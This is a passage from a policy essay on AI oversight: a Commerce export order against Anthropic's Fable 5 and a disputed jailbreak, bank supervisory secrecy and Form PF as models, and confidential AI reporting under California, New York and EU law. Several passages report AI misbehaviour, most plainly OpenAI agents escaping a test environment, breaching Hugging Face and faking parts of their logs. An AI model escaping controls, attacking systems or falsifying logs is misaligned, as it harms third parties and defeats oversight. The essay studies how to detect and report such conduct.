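He thinks some answers might also be technology under the EAR, for example if they helped someone build controlled hacking software. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. It also argues that answers don't exist until a user asks for them, so the order restricted only potential access to them, which BIS has said is not a release.

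The objection about what Lutnick restricted is stronger. Commerce could write another letter covering specific kinds of answers, and a model that gave such an answer to a foreign user would reveal information much as an engineer might. This theory supports blocking dangerous answers, but it's hard to see how it justifies stopping a foreign lawyer from asking Fable 5 to check a contract.

Commerce could instead argue that heavy use of a model gradually releases the technology behind it. In distillation, a developer asks a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling its models. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

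BIS's earlier advice also weakens the government's case. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the customer any commodity, software or technology.

The essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That argument seems less promising, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without releasing the software to the public.

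### The dispute over the jailbreak

A ban on all foreign users is easier to defend if Fable's safeguards were failing, because any of those users might then have obtained the hacking help that Anthropic meant to block. Rozenshtein relays the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

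Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company described it, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

By June 30 the company had reviewed Amazon's report more fully and disclosed that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Its first statement hadn't mentioned this code. But every other model the company tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

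These tests are good evidence against the claim that the jailbreak unlocked a unique cyber weapon, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The government published neither Amazon's report nor an analysis of its own, so outsiders couldn't easily check either account. The tests also don't show whether a skilled attacker could have extended the technique to find more serious flaws.

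Anthropic trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Before the voluntary testing framework was introduced, the company also promised the government earlier access to future models. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why Commerce needed to restrict the model worldwide.

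Some people suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves retaliation, but Commerce had published no standard that would help anyone rule it out.

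### The lawsuit and the bill

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It filed suit in federal court in Washington on June 23, claiming that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival, as Business Standard reported in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

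Commerce lifted the order a week later. No ruling in the case had become public by late November 2026, and the court may never issue one, because courts generally don't decide disputes that have ended. Legion could argue that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick could send another letter.

Congress could settle part of the legal question by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's remote access to an item over a network if the secretary first determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would probably cover a foreign user's conversation with Fable 5.

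The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, ABP Live reported in *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

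Critics of the June order can cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked authority over remote access, since the department would hardly need the bill if it already had that authority. BIS itself had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale. The argument isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access. It doesn't mention letters to individual companies, so Commerce might still be able to send one without telling the committees first.

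The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November applies to chips and servers, so it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the letter questioning the June order, later co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model when humans are losing control of it. According to Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law*, the sponsors' press release cites the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as precedent.

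### A similar letter to Larkfield

If Commerce learned about Larkfield's technique for running agents without supervision, it could send an "is informed" letter that afternoon, requiring a license before Larkfield shared the technique with any foreign person. American researchers could keep using it without security clearances, an advantage over classification. But the eight foreign researchers on Larkfield's team of 20 would have to stop immediately. Rozenshtein warned that a control on Anthropic's weights could similarly exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic's foreign employees got their exemption only after two weeks.

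Commerce would have a much weaker legal case for restricting the headline measure, because it isn't technology under the EAR. Lutnick's June order restricted the models, and Anthropic kept discussing Fable's capabilities in public while the order was in force.

But in practice, a company may obey an order first and argue about its legality later. Within hours of the order, Anthropic shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people, although the government's authority was doubtful. If Lutnick wrote to Larkfield claiming that its quarterly figures could help a foreign military, Larkfield might withhold them while its lawyers objected. The figures could be nearly worthless by the time the company won.

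It would also be harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic's customers knew immediately that Fable 5 was gone and could demand an explanation. If Larkfield left one table out of its next report, most readers wouldn't know it was missing.

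## Confidential reports to bank and private-fund regulators

A regulator that received the same tables from Larkfield every quarter would notice if one were missing. Financial regulators already collect reports like these in confidence. Bank supervisors treat the results of their examinations as confidential supervisory information (CSI), which even the bank may not make public. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds report the funds' holdings and borrowing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form PF. The SEC must keep these filings confidential, but an adviser can discuss its own figures.

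Form PF is the better model for AI. Under a rule like the one for banks, Larkfield could publish its claim that research runs 1.4 times as fast, but it couldn't tell the public that a government examiner thought the claim was wrong.

### Why a bank can't reveal its own rating

The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks, has its secrecy rules in 12 CFR Part 261. Under eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*, confidential supervisory information (CSI) is nonpublic information that falls within FOIA's Exemption 8, including whatever the Fed creates or obtains while supervising or investigating a bank. Examination reports and supervisors' letters are typical. Exemption 8 covers information "contained in or related to" the examination and condition reports that financial regulators write or use. Courts have read those words broadly, and in 1980 the federal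 appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the exemption to records about a bank that had already closed.

Any part of a document that would reveal confidential supervisory information (CSI) is also CSI, no matter who wrote it. If a bank's directors discuss an examiner's criticism, that part of their minutes is CSI. Because information stays nonpublic until the Fed itself discloses it, a bank can't confirm a rating that a newspaper has already printed.

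A bank's ordinary business records remain its own, so it can show investors its loan figures even though the Fed's copy of the same figures is CSI. CUI rules make a similar distinction, but they usually bind a company only if it signs an agreement, while a bank has to protect CSI simply because the Fed supervises it.

The best-known piece of CSI is the CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The bank learns its scores but can't publish them.

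The legal basis for this silence is weaker than its long history suggests. In *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, December 2019), Peter Conti-Brown, a financial historian at the Wharton School, identifies three grounds for it. A criminal statute forbids examiners to disclose confidential supervisory information (CSI), and Exemption 8 lets agencies refuse FOIA requests for it, but neither stops a bank from disclosing it. To prevent banks from doing so, the Fed relies on its view that CSI is government property, so that disclosing it without permission falls under the law against stealing public money and records. Conti-Brown finds this theory the least credible of the three. In Open Banker, three writers who usually disagree about bank policy also argue that the law doesn't support such extreme secrecy.

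There is a practical reason to bar even banks with good ratings from disclosing them. If disclosure were allowed, every bank rated 1 would advertise its score, and customers would suspect any bank that didn't. Banks rated 2 would then publish theirs to show that they weren't 3s. Before long, customers could infer a poor rating from a bank's silence almost as easily as from an announcement.

A bank may share CSI with its own directors, staff and affiliates where its business requires it, and with outside lawyers and auditors under certain conditions. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the Fed's 2020 revision of the rule gave banks more flexibility to share CSI without asking first. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* explained that, under the older version, a bank couldn't show CSI to a potential buyer or to a company insuring its directors,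 or hand it over in response to a private litigant's subpoena.

### What a judge can order a bank to produce

Shareholders who sue a failed bank usually want to know what the examiners told it. Regulators can object by invoking the bank examination privilege, which judges developed without a statute. In a 1992 passage quoted by Brookings, the appeals court in Washington justified the privilege by describing supervision as "an iterative process of comment by the regulators and response by the bank" that depends on good, often informal, communication between them.

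The privilege is narrower than the definition of CSI. It protects examiners' opinions and recommendations, along with the bank's replies, but not purely factual material. A judge can also order disclosure of opinions if the need for the evidence outweighs the harm to supervision. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't waive it. In 1995 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that Congress hadn't given the Fed power to issue regulations that make banks disobey a court's order to produce documents.

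If courts applied the same test to AI, an examiner's opinion that Larkfield rates its tasks too generously would get some protection in a lawsuit, but the number of tasks in each category would not.

### What outsiders didn't know about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. On March 8, 2023, its parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise $2 billion. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, or a quarter of the bank's deposits. They asked for another $100 billion on March 10, and California's bank regulator took over the bank, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

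Supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve (2023) later disclosed that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, three times the average for its peers. Of these, 20 were on governance and controls, six on liquidity, three on capital planning and two on money laundering and sanctions. The liquidity findings all dated from November 2021, sixteen months before the run, and covered the bank's emergency funding plan and internal stress tests, among other problems.

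Investors still knew some of the important facts from call reports, the detailed financial statements that banks publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* (2023) says that SVB's call reports showed its unrealized losses. But investors couldn't see the examiners' findings. They also didn't know that examiners had lowered the bank's overall rating to 3, "less than satisfactory", in August 2022, or that the parent company's governance was rated "Deficient-1". The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that in January 2023 supervisors planned to lower the bank's market-risk score too.

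The bank hadn't heard about that last downgrade. Examiners had discussed it in November. But the Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, postponed the new ratings until early 2023, and the bank failed before receiving them.

Publishing the ratings might therefore have done little good. By definition, a bank with an overall rating of 3 is unlikely to fail. SVB's liquidity score was still 2, or satisfactory, on the day of the run. The inspector general concluded that the ratings didn't match the bank's condition. The individual findings were a better warning, much as an expert would learn more from Larkfield's supporting data than from its headline measure.

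If the liquidity findings had become public in November 2021, they might have caused a run on SVB then. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. But an earlier run might have cost less, because interest rates hadn't yet risen and the bank could probably have sold its bonds without such heavy losses. Pressure from investors could also have led the bank to fix its problems. Nobody can say which of these would have happened.

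Becker sat on the board of directors of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his own bank, SVB. After deciding to downgrade SVB, officials considered removing him from the board, but they let him stay because his departure might have revealed CSI. The inspector general did not hear of Becker interfering in supervision, but still thought his position created an appearance of a conflict of interest.

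Members of Congress had little information before the failure. The Fed sometimes published totals for ratings and findings without naming the banks. GAO and inspectors general can read CSI, and Exemption 8 doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, but a committee has to know which bank to ask about. After the failures, lawmakers considered requiring regulators to tell the committees in confidence which banks had poor ratings.

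The Fed published its review on April 28, 2023. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the work, and staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote the report. In his cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors but also faulted supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The Fed also released more than two dozen confidential documents. Its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* include examination reports for 2016 through 2020 and a February 2023 briefing to the Board about rising interest rates. In its *Preface* (2023), the Fed explains that the exceptional events put disclosure in the public interest.

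The review described problems that call reports could not have shown. Staff said that pressure to reduce the burden on banks had led them to gather more evidence before acting, and sometimes not to act at all. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal and unpublished enforcement action, about its information technology. They then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Yet the Board rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, a grade that an outside critic could hardly have challenged without this evidence.

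### Candor, runs and the case for secrecy

Conti-Brown had criticized CSI more than three years before SVB failed. He argued that secrecy hides harmful practices from consumers and important risks from investors, and prevents well-run banks from proving that they are well run. Historians couldn't see some records more than a hundred years old, and regulators had deliberately destroyed others. His most drastic proposal was to abolish CSI. As alternatives, he suggested that regulators could publish ratings and redacted reports, or release everything after a delay, preferably of years rather than decades.

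After the failure, Conti-Brown told a Senate subcommittee that supervisors' failures become public while their successes stay secret (*Strengthening Accountability at the Federal Reserve*, 2023). He cited research suggesting that about 96 percent of American banks had managed the rise in interest rates, and he gave supervisors some of the credit. He welcomed the Fed's disclosures but thought the Fed was the wrong body to conduct a public investigation of itself. He wanted an independent inspector general, confirmed by the Senate.

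The arguments for keeping bank examinations secret date from a time when bank runs were common. According to Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special*, examiners worked in secret to avoid starting a panic and because they believed managers would speak candidly only in private. The article describes the federal legal basis for many of these secrecy traditions as surprisingly thin.

The argument about runs is the stronger one for banks. Even a sound bank can't repay all its depositors at once, so publishing a bad rating can start a run that makes the bank fail. This argument doesn't apply to AI. If the public learned that Larkfield's research was running 1.4 times as fast, customers would have no reason to rush to withdraw anything. A rival might move faster in response, but the disclosure wouldn't by itself make Larkfield fail.

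Larkfield's engineers might tell a government examiner that their staff survey was unreliable if they knew he wouldn't repeat it to reporters. An AI agency could protect that candor without forbidding Larkfield to disclose the agency's conclusions. If the agency also barred Larkfield from disclosing them, the public would see only the company's own figure, even if every official who had checked it disagreed.

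### The 2026 proposals for banks

Two other bank regulators proposed looser sharing rules in 2026. The board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) approved its proposal on June 25, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed on August 3. Its proposal would let banks share CSI without the agency's approval in six circumstances, for instance with affiliates or with American service providers that sign confidentiality agreements, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) also lists merger partners, trade associations, certain advisers and candidates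 for executive jobs as possible recipients.

The OCC also proposed ending heightened confidentiality after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). This would help historians but not anyone trying to hold current supervisors to account. Comments on the OCC's proposal were due on October 5, and Meyerson and Allexon still described it as a proposal two weeks later. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that differences from the Fed's rule would remain.

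Regulators have also had trouble keeping the information safe. *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reported that the three agencies announced a joint approach to highly sensitive bank data in July 2026, more than a year after the OCC told Congress that an intruder had accessed some of the data it held. Examiners may now read this data at the bank instead of copying it onto government systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the agencies would generally notify banks of a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it. An AI agency that collected technical methods from every leading developer would be a far more attractive target than any single developer.

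A joint OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on November 2 will also affect what examiners write down. It ties supervisory findings more closely to material financial harm, and away from faulty policies or paperwork alone, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026). The rule doesn't bind the Fed. The SVB case provides evidence for and against this change. Most of SVB's supervisory findings concerned governance and controls, and in hindsight they were real warnings, but the inspector general also found that examiners concentrated on such processes while the bank's finances got worse.

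### How Form PF works

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress worried that a large hedge fund could fail and bring down the banks that had lent to it. Section 404 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the SEC require reports from private-fund advisers for investor protection or "for the assessment of systemic risk". The SEC used this power to create Form PF, parts of which it shares with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator.

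Advisers registered with the SEC generally file if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. They report each fund's size, borrowing, performance and types of investor. Large hedge fund advisers, with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds, also report details of their investments, their lenders and how quickly they could sell their holdings. Most advisers file once a year, within 120 days of the end of their financial year, while large hedge fund advisers file within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

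Since December 2023, large hedge fund advisers have also had to report certain events at their biggest funds as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest. These events include a loss equal to 20 percent of a fund's value over ten business days, a failure to meet a lender's demand for more collateral, and withdrawal requests for more than half of the fund's net assets. Advisers can identify these events without deciding whether the financial system is in danger.

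Section 404 exempts the reports from FOIA, and the SEC generally can't be forced to disclose them. The SEC must make them available to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that watches for risks to the financial system. Other federal agencies can request them for work within their jurisdiction but must keep them just as confidential. The SEC can't withhold them from Congress, but Congress must agree to keep them confidential. A court can order disclosure in a case that the government or the SEC brings.

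All of these duties fall on the recipients. The section doesn't stop an adviser from telling a newspaper how much its fund borrowed, even after the adviser has reported the same number to the SEC. A law like this would avoid most of the First Amendment problems that arise when the government forbids a company to discuss its own work.

SEC staff publish quarterly aggregate statistics on private funds, including their total assets and borrowing, and round or conceal some figures that might identify an adviser. The SEC also reports to Congress every year on how it has used the data.

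### Four delays to a better form

The SEC and CFTC adopted a more detailed version of Form PF in February 2024. It would add information on funds' assets, financing, performance and investor concentration, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*. It would also help regulators find errors and compare filings from different advisers.

Advisers were supposed to start using the revised Form PF on March 12, 2025. The agencies moved the date to June 2025, then October 2025, then October 2026. The CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), dated August 31, postponed the date a fourth time, to July 1, 2027. In April 2026, the agencies had proposed raising the filing threshold and dropping some questions. Finance Magnates' *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%* reported that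 the proposal could cut the number of filers by 43 percent.

The agencies argue that advisers shouldn't pay to prepare for requirements that may soon disappear. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wanted staff to find out whether regulators could require fewer advisers to file without losing key risk information, according to Paul, Weiss' *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extended to October 1, 2026*. This is reasonable if small funds pose little risk to the system. But the agencies acknowledge that regulators won't have the extra data if there is a market crisis before July 2027. When the agencies announced the third delay, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw accused the SEC of trying to "buy ourselves more time to write them out of existence".

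Regulators can thus weaken a reporting system without Congress repealing it. A law on AI reporting should name the most important fields and set the first filing date, and leave the other details to the agency.

### A filing for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union require some confidential reports about AI risks, but a filing modeled on Form PF would track research acceleration at regular intervals. The following example shows what Larkfield might submit, using the invented figures from its quarterly report where they exist.

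| Field | Larkfield's entry | Would the agency publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks led by AI | 30 percent of 5,000 sampled tasks | Yes |
| Estimated research speed-up | 1.4 times, with a range of 1.2 to 1.7 | Yes |
| Definitions, and any changes to them | Results under both the old and new definitions for a year | Yes |
| Ratings by type of task | Counts, and how often two reviewers disagreed | No |
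| Use of computing power | Shares for experiments, final training runs and customers | No |
| Human review of AI work | Share reviewed, and defects found | No |
| AI systems evading human control | Number of cases, with a short description of each | No |

Many of these entries follow the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed. The range matters because nobody can observe how fast Larkfield would have worked without AI. If Larkfield tightened its definition of "led" and its share dropped from 30 to 22 percent, results under both the old and new definitions would let the agency see that the drop came from the new wording and not from a slowdown in research.

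The filing has no field for the technical method. Inspectors might still need to read task descriptions that reveal it, but they could do this at Larkfield's offices, as bank examiners may already do with highly sensitive material. Suppose they pick 200 of the 5,000 tasks at random and rate them again. If Larkfield's figure of 30 percent is right, about 60 should count as AI-led, and the sample would usually come within about 13 tasks of that. If the inspectors find only 40, they have good reason to question Larkfield's ratings. They could take only the counts back to the agency.

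Larkfield should file every quarter, within 30 days. Under Form PF's annual schedule, a change in January might not reach the agency until the end of the following April, almost sixteen months later. Anthropic's index rose to 26 percent in much less time than that. A quarterly filing would cut the longest wait to about four months, and urgent reports could cover sudden changes. Larkfield might have to file one within 72 hours of any of these events:

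- The share of research tasks led by AI rises by at least 10 percentage points within 30 days under the same definition.
- Larkfield first allows AI to make a type of high-stakes research decision without human approval.
- An AI system disables or evades a control on Larkfield's research computers.
- Larkfield's managers tell directors or investors that AI has doubled the pace of research.

A simple trigger such as "research becomes twice as fast" would be hard to enforce. A hedge fund can calculate its losses every day, but Larkfield can only estimate its speed-up, and its staff could spend months arguing over whether it was 1.9 or 2.1. The fourth trigger avoids that argument because it depends on what managers have said. Managers could respond by not putting such statements in writing, so the agency would still need the other three triggers.

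The agency should also publish whether it has checked each headline measure and whether it found serious problems. Bank supervisors would treat such a finding as confidential supervisory information, but here it would reveal little about Larkfield's methods. Without it, the public would have to trust either the company or an official who couldn't give his reasons. Detailed filings could stay confidential for two years, and longer only for pages that the agency showed still revealed a valuable method. Because Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers only regulators of financial institutions, Congress would have to write the confidentiality clause into the new law and cite Exemption 3.

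Larkfield might still misreport its progress, understating it to avoid attention or overstating it to impress investors. Random inspections, penalties for false filings, and protection for employees who report errors would help. But the agency would need staff who understand AI research, and those people can usually earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

### When an average reveals a rival

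The table allows the agency to publish each company's speed-up. A more cautious agency might publish only the industry average, much as the SEC publishes totals for private funds. But an average hides individual figures much better when it covers thousands of funds than when it covers a few AI developers.

Suppose *N* companies report speed-ups and the agency publishes their mean, *m*. A company with its own value, *x*, can multiply the mean by the number of companies to get the total, subtract its own value, and divide by the number of companies left:

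Mean of the other companies = (*Nm* − *x*) / (*N* − 1)

With three companies and a mean of 1.6, the total is 4.8. Larkfield subtracts its own 1.4 and learns that the other two total 3.4, an average of 1.7. It doesn't know how the 3.4 is split, but at least one of them must be well ahead. With only two companies and the same mean, Larkfield learns its rival's exact figure, 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8.

The leak gets worse if anyone else discloses a figure. If one rival in the three-company case announces on its website that its research runs 1.5 times as fast, Larkfield can calculate the third company's speed-up as 4.8 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 1.9, even though that company told only the agency. Two companies that shared their figures privately could calculate the third's in the same way.

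Rounding helps only a little. If the agency rounds the mean to one decimal place, the true value behind a published 1.6 could be anything from 1.55 to 1.65. Larkfield can still work out that its two rivals average between about 1.63 and 1.78. With 20 companies, Larkfield could work out from an exact mean of 1.6 only that the other 19 average about 1.61, and it would learn almost nothing about any one of them.

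Changes from one quarter to the next can also expose an individual company. If a fourth developer starts filing and the mean rises from 1.6 to 1.7, the total goes from 4.8 to 6.8. Anyone who believes the first three developers' figures haven't changed will conclude the newcomer's speed-up is 2.0. The FDIC faces a similar problem when it publishes the number of "problem" banks and their combined assets each quarter, without names. If it added a bank of SVB's size, the total would jump by about $200 billion, and in early 2023 only about twenty American banks had assets between $100 billion and $250 billion.

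The agency could publish broad bands, such as "between 1.25 and 2 times", or wait a year before releasing an average. Bands hide individual companies better but could also hide a rise from 1.3 to 1.9. A year's delay would make the average useless as a warning.

Publishing each company's figure for the headline measure is simpler than publishing an average. It discloses more, but it gives rivals no method to copy, and Congress and the public would learn about a sharp rise as soon as rivals did. The agency should be more careful with totals built from the supporting data. If only two companies report how they divide their computing power, each could subtract its own figure from an industry total to find exactly how much the other uses for experiments.

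## Confidential reports under California, New York and European AI law

Larkfield could file confidential reports without a new federal law. California has required some since January 2026, New York will from January 1, 2027, and the European Union expects them from companies that sell the largest models there. But these laws concern catastrophic risk, and none specifically requires a company to report how fast its research is progressing. Suppose the share of Larkfield's research tasks led by AI rises from 30 to 60 percent in one quarter, and its estimated research speed-up rises from 1.4 to 2.5 times. Regulators would probably learn of this only if Larkfield treated the jump as relevant to catastrophic risk.

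### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies Cal OES of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES accepts them through a secure portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

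These summaries may not cover research acceleration, even though it comes from internal use, because the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It includes only the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

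Faster research is none of these things. Larkfield might still mention its jump to 2.5, because faster research would give its staff less time to notice agents evading their controls. Or it might decide that its controls were adequate and leave the figure out. The company can't easily skip the assessment, since it must publish a framework for managing the risks of internal use and then follow it. But SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a few paragraphs that omit the headline measure and the supporting data might be enough.

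An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Companies must still publish their frameworks and a report on each new model they release. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to file the full text with the state, so an official who suspects that a company has redacted too much can't simply compare the two versions.

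### Who in California would find out

Only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. Incident reports and reports from employees are also exempt from that law, but the office or the Attorney General may send those to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. CalMatters (2025) reported that the copies lawmakers receive may have trade secrets blacked out.

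Neither the clause that permits this sharing nor the clauses on annual reports mention the internal-use summaries. From 2027, the office must give the Legislature and governor anonymized totals on safety incidents each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. So even if Larkfield put its speed-up in a summary, the figure might never be shared beyond a small group of emergency officials. Larkfield itself could publish it at any time, because the confidentiality duties apply to the state.

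SB 53 also forbids companies to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

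But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that agents now led 60 percent of Larkfield's research would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The Assembly analysis shows that one change removed contractors, which matters for acceleration data because a company might hire them to rate the tasks.

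### The hack that California didn't have to hear about

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). At a California hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

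Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

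That last provision arguably covers the OpenAI case. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Snow's conclusion is defensible if the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. But the developer judges this first, and if it reads the definition narrowly, the state may never receive the facts it would need to disagree.

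OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would help with another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but Larkfield's research could speed up without any agent breaching another organization's security.

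In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the state will need to get enough information about serious incidents and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. On November 18, California published recommendations for further safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

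### New York's broader powers

New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copies most of California's definitions, so Larkfield could leave its speed-up out of its summaries in New York too. But it gives officials more ways to request and share the figure.

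| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Sharing those summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | At the state's discretion |
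| Annual report on incidents | From 2027, with anonymized totals | From 2028, with totals and anything else relevant to model safety |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers will file New York's reports with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks. The office could use its annual report to tell legislators that research was accelerating across the industry, as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security. With only a few developers filing, it would have to avoid publishing averages that let one company work out another's figure.

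The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to try to require a quarterly filing on research acceleration, modeled on Form PF, without waiting for the legislature. Larkfield might object that the act is about catastrophic risk and that the office had exceeded its authority. But the act's wording is broad, and its stated purpose includes alerting the government when advanced capabilities emerge.

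New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its exemption from the state's public records law also seems to cite the wrong section. The exemption covers internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit summaries of them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the summaries aren't exempt. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, and the legislature could easily correct the reference.

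### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that sell general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. By the time they put a model on the market, companies that sign the code give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

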